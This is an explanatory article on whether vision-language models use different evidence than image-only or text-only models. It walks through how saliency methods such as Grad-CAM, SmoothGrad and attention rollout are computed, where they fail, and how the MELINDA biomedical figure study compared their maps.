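# Do multimodal vision-language models attend to different evidence than unimodal models? Saliency comparisons and their limits

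## The question, the three kinds of model, and what a saliency map shows

A vision-language model takes images and text together and produces an output such as a caption, an answer or a class label. A saliency map gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to one output. Researchers usually draw the scores as colours laid over the image or the words. For some tasks, they train a vision-language model and two simpler models, one that gets only the image and one that gets only the text, and compare their maps. The vision-language model's map often looks more concentrated. Whether this means the model has found better evidence depends on what the maps measure and on what else differs between the models.

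*MELINDA* (Wu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of biomedical figures. One figure, from a cell biology paper, has several panels and a caption that explains them in turn. For the experiment in panel B, researchers kept a protein named p115 on ice for an hour with other proteins, then used antibodies to pull some of those proteins out of the solution, a step known as immunoprecipitation. Expert curators labeled the experiment "affinity chromatography", a family of methods that catch a molecule by what it binds to. A model has to assign the same label.

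An image-only model, trained for the task on images alone, receives the whole figure with no indication that the question concerns panel B. A text-only model receives the caption's sentences about panel B, plus any opening and closing remarks about the whole figure. These two models are unimodal. The joint model receives the figure and the same text, and can combine them before it answers.

The comparison is uneven because the image-only model is not given any information about which panel a label refers to. If panel A shows a different kind of experiment from another panel, the same figure can appear in the dataset twice with different labels, and the image-only model gets identical pixels both times. This alone may explain a saliency map scattered over all the panels.

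### Tokens, attention and the picture

Most joint models are transformers, which are neural networks that process a sequence of tokens through a stack of similar layers. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the network represents each one as a long list of numbers. Every layer updates each token's list by mixing in information from the other tokens. An attention weight is the share of this mix that comes from a particular token, and the weights for each token's update add up to one. The token for "immunoprecipitated" might draw a tenth of its update from "antibodies" and almost nothing from "the".

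Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own weights. A modest joint model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 tables of attention weights for a single input. A single picture of "the model's attention" shows either a selection or an average of these tables.

The model also has to turn pictures into tokens. It does this with a vision encoder, usually a network already trained for some other purpose. Geigle, Liu and colleagues (2022) distinguish three common kinds of encoder in *One does not fit all!*. One produces a grid of features covering the image, another cuts the image into equal square patches, and the third uses an object detector to pick out regions.

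An object detector is a network that finds objects from a fixed list of classes and draws a box around each. *ViLT* (Kim, Son and Kim, 2021) describes how a detector supplies image features to a joint model. A convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image, first reduces the picture to a coarse grid of features. A second component uses that grid to mark boxes that are likely to hold an object, called region proposals or regions of interest. The detector then discards boxes that largely duplicate one another, leaving up to a few thousand. It computes features for each remaining box, removes more boxes class by class, and ends with fewer than a hundred. Most joint models of the period used a detector trained on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs annotated with 1,600 classes of object. Scientific figures seldom have such annotations, and Wu and colleagues warn that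 detectors trained on other images transfer badly to them.

### From boxes to patches

Between 2019 and 2021, most joint models got their visual input from object detectors. Su, Zhu and colleagues introduced one such model in *VL-BERT* (2019), and it was later one of the joint models used for the biomedical figures. VL-BERT takes a sequence of elements, each a word or a region of interest. Its saliency maps are complicated to read because every word element also carries a feature computed from the entire image, so visual information can enter the model without passing through any proposed box.

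VL-BERT sends words and boxes through one stack of layers. Other models, such as ViLBERT and LXMERT, use a separate stack for each input and exchange information between the stacks in later layers. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) calls these designs single-stream and dual-stream. In both, the detector draws its boxes before the model uses the caption.

Kim and colleagues built ViLT without a detector, largely for speed, because extracting the visual features had come to take more computation than combining them with the text. ViLT instead cuts the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and turns each square into a token with one matrix multiplication, so an image of 384 by 640 pixels becomes 240 tokens.

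Later models were built around large language models. LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), keeps a pre-trained vision encoder that works on patches. A single trainable matrix converts the encoder's output into the same kind of lists of numbers that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them along with the text. Joining an encoder to a language model is still the most common design, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, a 2026 survey by An, Lu and colleagues.

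Some recent models do without the encoder as well. In the family described by Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), most sizes have a vision encoder that works on 16-pixel patches, but the 12-billion-parameter version has no vision encoder. It multiplies each raw 48-by-48-pixel square by a single matrix, adds the square's position in the image, and leaves the rest of the visual processing to the language model. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes this version and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open-weight models to handle text, sound and images in this way. Smaller encoder-free models for images and text, such as Fuyu-8B, came earlier.

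The change affects what a map can look like. If the scores belong to visual tokens, a map from a detector-based model can highlight only whole boxes, each of which tends to enclose something that resembles an object. A map from a patch-based model highlights squares whose edges need not follow those of objects, so a single square may include part of a blot and the letter that labels the panel. *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book by Vo (2026), notes that region tokens suit tasks about separate objects but may miss the context of the whole image. Tight maps from a 2019 model and a 2026 model are therefore different kinds of map, whether or not either is accurate.

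### Four claims in one picture

Some researchers use attention weights directly as saliency scores. Others compute the scores from gradients, with methods such as Grad-CAM for images and SmoothGrad for words. A gradient measures how fast the output score would change if a value in the input or in a layer changed slightly. Whatever the method, the saliency scores describe one output of one model for one input.

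Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input were more relevant to a decision than others. That claim can be tested, but a sentence like "the model looks at the blot in panel B" can express at least four different claims.

"The map is high here" is the weakest claim, since it reports the result of a calculation. The map is enough to support it if the researcher states the method, the settings and which output the map is for. Two methods can give different maps for the same model and the same figure even if neither has an error.

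"The layer attends here" is a claim about attention weights, and only weights recorded from a named layer and named heads can support it. A Grad-CAM map does not record these weights. The image-only model in the opening case is a convolutional network and has no attention weights of this kind, although people commonly say that it "attends" to things. Geigle and colleagues use attention weights to estimate which vision encoder matters most for the final answer, but add that this is only an estimate because the tokens have also been exchanging information. By the middle layers, the token that began as a patch of the blot may hold much information from the caption.

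A model's evidence is the parts of the input whose change would change its output. To show that the output depends on an area, a researcher has to change that area and measure what happens to the answer. In the erasure test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, deleting the highest-scoring parts should change the decision, and deleting the lowest-scoring parts should leave it the same. For the p115 figure, one would blank out the blot in panel B and see whether the score for "affinity chromatography" falls. In *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, Zhu and Wu (2026) use attention weights to describe how information moves between image and text, then intervene on the model in separate experiments to test whether those patterns affect its answers.

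Judging whether an area is the right evidence for the task requires a standard from outside the model. Wu and colleagues explain that experts who classify biomedical figures look for terms for assays and methods in the caption and for blots, graphs and microscope images in the figure. Such experts can mark the relevant areas, and localisation then measures how well a map's high scores fall on those areas. Good localisation shows that the map agrees with the experts, but not that the model used what they marked.

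Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation. Erasure comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but it is still a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe the decision process directly, that the available tests rest on different assumptions, and that their results can vary with the task and the model.

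One of these claims can easily be true when another is false. Suppose the joint model's map peaks on the blot in panel B, exactly where an expert would point. The researcher blanks out the blot and the answer stays the same, because the word "immunoprecipitated" in the caption was enough to determine it. The map was plausible, but the output did not depend on the blot. Now suppose a journal that publishes many binding experiments prints its panel letters in an unusual typeface. An image-only model might learn to rely on the letters. Its map would peak on the "B", and covering the letter would lower the score, so the output would depend on the letter even though the letter is worthless as evidence about the experiment.

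### Why compare maps at all

The typeface is an example of a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in a particular dataset but has nothing to do with the task. If the test figures come from the same journals, the shortcut works on them too, so accuracy won't reveal it, but a saliency map that highlights the panel letters can. This is the least demanding use of saliency, because researchers only need the map to suggest where to look, and can then test the model with the letters covered.

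A joint model may outscore both unimodal models because it used the caption to find the right panel, because it drew more information from the caption alone, or because it had better pretraining. Zhu and Wu observe that a final score does not show how image and text interact inside a model. A pair of saliency maps may help show this, but the maps can explain the gain in accuracy only if each model's output depends on the areas its map highlights, and if the difference between the maps comes from the added input rather than another difference between the models.

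People also use saliency maps to justify trusting a model, and a mistaken map can then do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A convincing map can also hide the shortcuts that other researchers hope to find with maps. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* raises this danger for language models in particular.

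People may make better decisions with saliency maps even if the maps don't show how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve.

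## How the maps are computed and where they fail

Common saliency methods calculate quite different things. Grad-CAM uses the activations of a late layer, SmoothGrad uses small changes to the input, and other methods start from attention weights. The maps look similar, so the differences are easy to miss.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced this method in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional networks, the type of image-only model used in the biomedical example. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of small grids, called channels. Each channel's numbers, called activations, are high where a particular visual pattern appears in the image.

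The researcher chooses a class and computes the gradient of its score with respect to every activation in the layer. The average gradient over all positions in a channel becomes that channel's weight. Grad-CAM multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the channels position by position, and replaces every negative total with zero:

wₖ = average over positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ

map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

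Here y is the class score before the network turns scores into probabilities, and Aₖ is the grid of activations in channel k. The map has the same resolution as the layer's grid, which is 14 by 14 in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image.

Suppose the layer has two channels on a 2×2 grid, and the class is "affinity chromatography". Channel 1 responds to dark bands like those in a blot. Channel 2 responds to the texture of microscope images, which mostly go with other experiments in the training data.

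| Position | Channel 1 activation | Channel 1 gradient | Channel 2 activation | Channel 2 gradient | Weighted sum | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 6 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.4 | 3 | −1.0 | −3 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradients average 0.5 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2. The weighted sum at the top right is 0.5 × 6 − 1 × 1 = 2, the brightest spot on the map. The bottom left has the largest sum in absolute terms, −3, because the microscope texture there counts strongly against the class. The last step sets this to 0, so the square looks the same as the bottom right, where the two channels cancel out. The map therefore omits part of the model's evidence, since covering the bottom left would probably raise the class score.

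Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative totals because they wanted to see what supports a class, and they expected the negative areas to belong to other classes in the picture. Their maps were worse at locating objects without this step. Removing the negative totals therefore makes sense when the goal is to locate objects, but it can mislead when comparing two models. A model that relies heavily on evidence against a class may get a map with large empty areas, which makes the model look focused.

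Averaging the gradients loses information too. Channel 1 has a gradient of only 0.2 at the top right, but the map uses the average, 0.5. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would give 1.6 at the top left and 0.7 at the top right, so the top left would rank above the top right instead of below it.

Some evidence directly supports the method. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with covering parts of an image one at a time and measuring the effect on the score. In an example with a cat and a dog, the two approaches produced very similar maps. Grad-CAM took far less computation.

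### SmoothGrad for pixels and for words

The gradient of the class score with respect to the input gives a score for every pixel, but the resulting maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest one reason. They changed an image so slightly that nobody could see the difference and the network still classified it correctly, and the gradient at a single pixel swung sharply all the same. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient, repeat this with fresh noise, and take the average:

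SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [g(x + e₁) + g(x + e₂) + … + g(x + eₙ)]

In this formula g is the gradient of the class score, and each e is a new draw of noise. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye. They preferred noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

For text, researchers add noise to a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input, because they can't add it to the word itself. They then get a gradient for every number in the list, often hundreds for each word, and have to combine these into one score.

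The method of combining a word's gradients into one score can change which word ranks higher. Suppose each embedding had only three numbers, with average gradients of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 for "antibodies" and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for "ice". Adding them gives 0.2 for "antibodies" and 0.4 for "ice", so "ice" scores higher. Taking the square root of the sum of squares gives 0.65 and 0.24, so "antibodies" scores higher. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, use addition for their text maps and note that positive and negative values cancel out.

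Adding noise can also push some of an image's values outside the valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62% of a SmoothGrad map to noise from this source. The problem may be worse for text, where a noisy embedding usually corresponds to no word.

Averaging doesn't fix every weakness of gradients either. Smilkov and colleagues note that a feature can have a strong overall effect but a small gradient if the model's score has levelled off. If "immunoprecipitated" and "antibodies" are each enough to determine the answer, a slight change to either may barely change the model's score, so both words can get low saliency scores.

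### Attention weights in models with two inputs

The simplest map for a transformer shows attention weights directly. In Chefer, Gur and Wolf's *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, "raw attention" means the weights of the last layer alone. Many classifiers add a special classification token to the input and read the answer from it. The researcher averages this token's weights on the image tokens over the heads and colours each image patch by its average weight.

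In a classifier of this kind, the map is the same for every class, so it cannot separate evidence for "affinity chromatography" from evidence for the label that the model ranked last. Attention weights also leave out the content that each token passes on, so a token can receive a large weight and have little effect on the output. Attention rollout, an older method, combines the layers by multiplying their attention matrices. Chefer and colleagues object that rollout still doesn't distinguish positive from negative contributions.

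Their own method weights attention by gradients. In each head, they multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. They set negative products to zero and then average over the heads:

Ā = average over heads of max(0, A × ∂y/∂A)

For example, a layer with three heads might have attention weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 from the classification token to the blot, with gradients of 0.1, 0.9 and −0.4. The products are 0.06, 0.09 and −0.20. The method sets the negative product to zero, so the average is 0.05, far below the plain average attention of 0.4. If the negative product were kept, the average would be slightly below zero. The method therefore marks the blot as support for the class even though, on balance, attention to it counts against the class in this layer.

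To follow information through the layers, the method keeps a running table R. Each row lists how relevant every token is to one particular token, and at the start each token is relevant only to itself. Every self-attention layer updates the table:

R ← R + ĀR

Multiplying by R passes relevance back to earlier sources of information. If the classification token draws on the patch with the blot, and that patch already contains information from the panel letter, the letter receives some of the relevance.

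In a single-stream model, one table covers all tokens, and the classification token's row scores the words and the image together. A dual-stream model needs four tables: one for the text tokens among themselves, one for the image tokens among themselves, and one for each direction between text and image. The two tables between text and image start at zero because neither input has yet received anything from the other. When the text draws on the image, the update is:

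R(text, image) ← R(text, image) + N(text)ᵀ Ā N(image)

N(text) and N(image) are the within-text and within-image tables, rescaled so that the information a token has gathered from its neighbours counts as much as the token itself. They account for the information exchanged among words and among image regions.

Maps can also be computed from similarity scores. ColPali, which searches documents by their page images, uses these scores to show which patches of a page resemble each word of a query. Zimmermann and Boussard say in *Needle in a Patched Haystack* that such maps are fragile and often misleading.

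### Models that write their answers

A generative model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token has its own map. In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) compute these maps from attention alone. For each answer token, they combine its attention weights on the image tokens across all heads and layers, then place the result on the vision encoder's grid of patches.

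In *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, Dong and Crisan (2025) computed saliency maps by multiplying attention by gradients in models that answer questions about charts. They got a different map for each layer and each word of the question, and often no single map represented the whole process. They write that reading the maps can be "more of an art than a science".

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces image tokens to the answer through that reasoning. It multiplies the attention weights between image and reasoning by those between reasoning and answer. If a reasoning word has an attention weight of 0.2 on a patch, and an answer word has a weight of 0.5 on that reasoning word, the patch gets 0.1 along this path. The method then estimates how much each patch adds to the answer token's score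 and discards negative amounts. The map omits information that passes directly from the image to the answer. *Saliency-R1* also uses the maps in training, which rewards the model for placing more of the map's total inside boxes drawn by people. Good localisation in a model trained this way is therefore partly a result of the training target.

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) merges the token maps into one map for the whole answer. Within each layer, the method multiplies attention by its positive gradient and gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are large. It then combines the layers, favouring those with large gradients and those near the output. Finally, it averages the maps of the answer tokens, weighting each token by how closely it relates to the question and how probable the model considered it.

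Shen tested GLIMPSE on a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, using photographs and questions for which people had supplied their own attention maps. GLIMPSE's maps had a rank correlation of 0.25 with the human ones, against 0.015 for raw attention and 0.02 for Grad-CAM. Earlier researchers had used another method on a different model, found a correlation of −0.20, and concluded that such models attend to different things than people do. Shen replies that attribution results are highly sensitive to the choice of method. The same applies to GLIMPSE. Without its built-in preference for later layers, its maps gave below-average scores to the places where people had looked.

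Gong et al. and Shen also ran a graded form of the erasure test, called deletion. They removed the highest-scoring parts of each image step by step and measured the model's remaining confidence in its original answer. The table gives results for the first 30% of the image, and lower is better. Only numbers in the same column are comparable, because Gong et al. report the confidence left after 30% is removed, while Shen reports the average confidence up to that point.

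| Method | Gong and colleagues (3-billion-parameter model, captions) | Shen (32-billion-parameter model, questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 73.5 | 0.723 |
| Attention rollout | 58.5 | 0.901 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.3 | 0.782 |
| The study's own method | 50.3 | 0.617 |

Rollout does much better than raw attention in the first column but is the worst of the four methods in the second. The best method in one study may therefore not be the best for another model.

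Surprisingly, the human maps in Shen's test scored 0.589, beating every method, including GLIMPSE, even though the people who made them knew nothing about the model. A map can apparently score well on deletion by covering informative parts of the image, even if it contains no information about the model. A good deletion score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a map reflects the particular way one model reaches an answer.

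### One name, many procedures

Grad-CAM needs a grid of activations with channels, and a vision transformer has no single equivalent. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers and read 175 of them. Their August 2026 audit shows that the name "Grad-CAM" leaves much of the method unspecified when it is applied to a transformer.

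A researcher first has to choose which numbers inside the transformer to use as the activations. Wall and colleagues list six candidates in each layer, including the token representations before attention, the attention weights and the layer's output. The researcher also has to choose between gradients averaged over the patches and gradients from the classification token alone. Across the twelve layers of a standard vision transformer, these choices give at least 144 possible maps. Wall and colleagues put the total at "well over 100".

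These maps all come from one photograph of a terrier, with the same network and the same class. Some highlight the dog, some highlight the background, and some look almost like negatives of the others. Middle layers often gave more convincing maps than the last layer. When gradients are averaged over the patches, the last layer's map can be nearly blank, because the classifier receives only the classification token and the patches at that layer no longer affect the score. A map that is blank for this reason doesn't show how widely the model drew on the image.

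Few papers describe which version they used. Of the 175 papers, 101 cited only the original method or others designed for convolutional networks, and 17 cited only a popular software library. Only 26 justified their version or explicitly relied on an earlier paper that applied the method to transformers. Wall and colleagues found 13 distinct procedures among these 26. The sample comes from a limited set of publishers, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

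Saliency maps for vision-language models, the subject of 54 papers in the audit, require further choices. In a model with attention from text to image, each word has its own map. In an example with BLIP, a vision-language model, changing either the word or the layer changed the map substantially. An image-only model has no words to choose from. When a study reports "Grad-CAM" for both an image-only model and a joint model, the first map may therefore be a class map from a convolutional layer and the second a map of word-to-patch attention. That difference alone could make the joint model's map look tighter.

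Researchers can also choose the most attractive version of a map without meaning to mislead anyone. Wall and colleagues warn about this. About 77% of the papers they read used the maps only as illustrations, where a poor choice is hard to notice.

### Maps without a common scale

Even when the method is clearly described, the values in two maps rarely mean the same thing. Raw attention weights sum to one, while Grad-CAM values depend on the size of the activations and gradients in one layer. A map may be computed for a class score in one model and for a next-word score or an image-sentence matching score in another. The patches or boxes also differ in size, so a single high value covers a different amount of the image in each map.

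The colours then remove what remains of the scale. Wall and colleagues give the usual formula, which stretches every map to run from 0 to 1:

displayed value = (L − lowest L) / (highest L − lowest L)

In the two-by-two example, rescaling turns the map values 1, 2, 0 and 0 into 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. Maps with values of 0.001, 0.002, 0 and 0, or of 10.1, 10.2, 10 and 10, produce exactly the same picture, even though every square in the last map matters almost equally. Every map gets a red spot unless all its values are identical. The spot shows which part scored highest in that map, not whether the image mattered to the answer.

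Smilkov and colleagues describe other display choices that greatly affect the maps. They cap values at the 99th percentile because a few pixels often have gradients so extreme that the rest of the map would look almost black. Taking absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs, but it shows evidence for and against a class in the same colour. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel value, which makes maps sharper partly because the photograph itself is sharp. If black has the value 0, such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network relies heavily on the ball.

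Shen mentions that removing punctuation, or adding an instruction to find the important regions before answering, can make GLIMPSE's maps more concentrated. A light blur can also be added for appearance. All of these choices can change measures of spread such as entropy. Two copies of a model trained from different random seeds may also give different maps, even with identical settings.

### Tests with randomised models

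A saliency map that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this for image classifiers in two ways. First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared each new map with the original. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

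Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because they kept producing much the same picture after every weight in the network had been randomized. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. The pictures from both methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that requires no training.

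Two methods that multiply gradients by the input gave mixed results. In their maps of one photograph, the outline of a bird remained visible long after much of the network was random, so a viewer would have thought that little had changed. But the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores dropped to about zero almost immediately. Grad-CAM's pass also depends somewhat on the measure, because by one index of visual structure its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

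A method that returned pure noise would pass both tests, so passing shows little. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports a reply by Yona and Greenfeld, who argue that failing need not mean a method is insensitive to the weights in general, because for some combinations of method and task the structure of an untrained network can be enough to produce a convincing map.

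Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the weight test on images and text. They used integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two inputs. The image maps kept their structure after randomisation. The text maps, from a BERT language model trained to classify film reviews, changed almost completely. The researchers attribute this partly to positive and negative values cancelling when the numbers in an embedding are added up. The same method can therefore do badly on images and well on text, and neither result shows how it will perform in a joint model.

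### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers who study language models have argued about attention weights since 2019. Chaszczewicz's account of the debate begins with *Attention is not Explanation*, in which Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance and whether different weights would change a model's output. They found no consistent agreement with gradients or with the effect of removing one word at a time. They also shuffled the weights and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly the same, and they often found such alternatives.

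In one example, a text says that John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. The model's attention peaks on the word "garden" in the sentence about Sandra, which looks like good reading comprehension. But moving the peak to "garden" in the sentence about John hardly changes the output, so the model would have given the same answer with its attention on the wrong sentence.

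Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each example, which doesn't show that any trained model would use such weights consistently. When they trained a complete rival model, it produced alternative weights that were closer to the originals than Jain and Wallace's were, but less useful than the originals when given to a simpler network. They also set aside datasets on which a model with equal weights for all words did just as well, since attention has nothing to explain there. They concluded that attention isn't the only true explanation of a model's decision, but that experiments so far hadn't ruled it out as an explanation.

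Later studies addressed separate parts of the question. Serrano and Smith found that removing the words with the highest gradients flipped a model's decision more easily than removing those with the highest attention. Vashishth and colleagues noted that the critics had all tested a single type of language task, and reported that attention explains more in other types. Neely and colleagues rejected judging attention by comparing it with other measures, because this assumes that one of the measures is nearly right, and the measures they tried correlated only weakly with one another. In 2023, Chaszczewicz described the debate as still open.

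For joint models, the most useful part of the dispute is Jain and Wallace's method, in which they changed the attention and observed the output. A researcher can do the same with attention between words and image patches.

### Closed models

Almost all of these methods need access to a model's internals. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Chefer and colleagues' method compute gradients through the network, and GLIMPSE does so once for every token of the answer. Raw attention and rollout need no gradients, but researchers still have to record the attention weights, which in practice means running the model themselves. Companies that offer a model only through an online service normally return neither gradients nor attention weights. Dong and Crisan therefore drew maps for four open models and compared these models with GPT-4o and Gemini only on accuracy.

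Masking methods need only inputs and outputs, so researchers can apply them to closed models. They take a lot of compute, though. Shen notes that the number of runs grows quickly with the size of the image and the length of the answer.

Some studies nevertheless present attention maps for closed models. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026), Wang and Vallejo recorded where ten students looked in 33 pictures of streets, corridors and other everyday scenes. They compared the resulting gaze maps with maps from GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Claude. Average correlations with the human maps ranged from 0.43 for Claude to 0.57 for Gemini Pro.

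To make these maps, Wang and Vallejo used a prompt, given in the appendix, that instructs the model to act as an expert on visual saliency and predict where many observers would look during ten seconds of free viewing. The model has to return 20 to 25 points with coordinates and weights, giving high weights to faces, vehicles and hazards and slightly favouring the centre of the picture. Wang and Vallejo then drew a disc at each point and blurred the result into a heat map.

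These maps are the models' predictions about people, partly shaped by the hints in the prompt. They don't measure the models' attention, because the procedure doesn't use the networks' internal weights or gradients. They also aren't the models' reports of their own attention, because the models were never prompted to say what they used. A model could make excellent predictions about people and still rely on quite different parts of the picture when it answers a question.

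*UIGaze* (2026) tests how well nine models predict human gaze on 1,980 images of user interfaces. GPT-5.4 came first with a correlation of 0.41, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.34, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 0.14. Gemini Pro had come first on Wang and Vallejo's street scenes. The model versions and images differ between the two studies, so skill at predicting gaze may not carry over from one kind of image to another.

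A researcher could instead ask a closed model which parts of a figure it used for its answer. This self-report would need checking too, since Gong and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's written reasoning was inconsistent with its final answer. The researcher could check it by covering the areas the model named and asking the question again.

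## The MELINDA study: one side-by-side comparison in full

In the study behind the p115 example, Wu and colleagues used two of these methods, Grad-CAM for figures and SmoothGrad for captions. They drew maps for separate image-only and text-only models and for a joint model, compared them side by side, and concluded that the joint model's maps were more concentrated. They also counted how often the image-only and joint models highlighted the right part of a figure, and compared the highest-scoring caption words.

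### The dataset

The labels come from IntAct, a public database of molecular interactions. For each experiment, IntAct's curators record the article, the figure panel and the methods used. Wu and colleagues wrote software that downloads these articles, extracts the figures and splits each caption by panel. The resulting dataset, MELINDA, contains 5,371 figure-caption pairs from 2,833 figures in 1,497 articles. Many figures therefore appear in more than one pair.

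Each pair has four labels. An interaction label gives the method used to detect an interaction between molecules, and a participant label gives the method used to identify the molecules. Each label has a coarse and a fine version.

| Label set | Number of labels | Label for panel B of the p115 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, coarse | 7 | identification by antibody |
| Participant, fine | 45 | western blot |
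| Interaction, coarse | 15 | affinity chromatography |
| Interaction, fine | 85 | anti-bait coip |

"Anti-bait coip" is immunoprecipitation with an antibody against the "bait", the protein whose binding partners the experimenters want to find.

The researchers used 4,344 pairs for training, 449 for validation and 578 for testing. They kept all pairs from one article in the same set, so a model can't do well on the test by recognising an article it was trained on. The split doesn't separate journals, so a model could still use shortcuts such as a journal's typeface.

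Three non-experts checked 100 random pairs against the original articles. Eight images were missing part of the figure, and four captions didn't match their source or their figure. The software also attaches a caption's closing sentences to every panel, although some of them describe only the last panel, so a model may receive text about the wrong experiment.

Wu and colleagues compare their models with human experts, whose accuracy they put at about 100%. They infer this figure rather than measure it, because experts assigned the labels.

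### Accuracy

The image-only model is ResNet-101, a convolutional network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The main text-only model is SciBERT, a transformer trained on scientific papers, and the researchers also tried RoBERTa, a larger language model. Two simpler models combine image and text without joint pretraining. Naive late fusion joins the output features of ResNet-101 and SciBERT and passes them to a small classifier. A stacked attention network relates the two sets of features to each other in several steps. The remaining two models are ViLBERT, the dual-stream design, and VL-BERT, the single-stream design.

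The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 578 test items. The researchers trained each model separately for each label set and tried several versions of most models. The table shows the best score in each column.

| Model | Input | Interaction, coarse | Interaction, fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label every time | none | 63.67 | 23.18 |
| ResNet-101 | image | 70.24 | 29.20 |
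| SciBERT | text | 87.00 | 67.10 |
| RoBERTa | text | 88.60 | 67.10 |
| Naive late fusion | both | 88.10 | 70.20 |
| Stacked attention network | both | 88.90 | 70.40 |
| ViLBERT | both | 90.83 | 72.84 |
| VL-BERT | both | 89.96 | 74.65 |

ResNet-101 does only a little better than always guessing the most common label. The captions are far more informative. On the coarse labels, VL-BERT beats SciBERT by 17 of the 578 test items and RoBERTa by 8. On the fine labels, it beats both by 7.6 percentage points, or about 44 items. That lead was much smaller on the validation items, where VL-BERT scored 67.48% and the best text-only model scored 65.70%.

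Wu and colleagues suggest that finer labels require combining image and text in subtler ways. They also argue that the task inherently requires both inputs, because different methods can produce similar-looking figures and because IntAct's manual requires curators to look at the figures. But that rule for curators doesn't show that a model needs the figures, and SciBERT gets 87% of the coarse labels right without them.

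The saliency comparison uses ResNet-101, SciBERT and VL-BERT, and shows maps for the coarse interaction labels. On those labels, neither SciBERT nor VL-BERT was the best model of its kind (text-only and joint, respectively). Using SciBERT does have an advantage, since VL-BERT's text part started from SciBERT's weights.

### Three examples

The paper's main figure shows three test items, with the unimodal models' maps on the left and the joint model's maps on the right. Wu and colleagues picked one item that the unimodal and joint models all classified correctly, one that only the joint model got right, and one that only the unimodal models got right.

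The MELINDA paper describes the image maps as going from dispersed to "more detailed and finer-grained" when the model also has the caption. It also reports that the joint model gives less weight to common words such as "from", "and" and "of", and more to technical terms. According to the paper, the image-only model, with no caption to guide it, tends to focus on spurious patterns in the two items that the joint model got right.

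The item that only the joint model got right should be the best case for this reading. Wu and colleagues mention a case where the joint model's attention to the image had "diverged" but the model picked up the keyword "fluorescence", which the text-only model had missed. They don't name the item, but it is presumably this one, since the text-only model got the other two right. If so, they credit the joint model's success to a word in the caption, not to a tighter image map.

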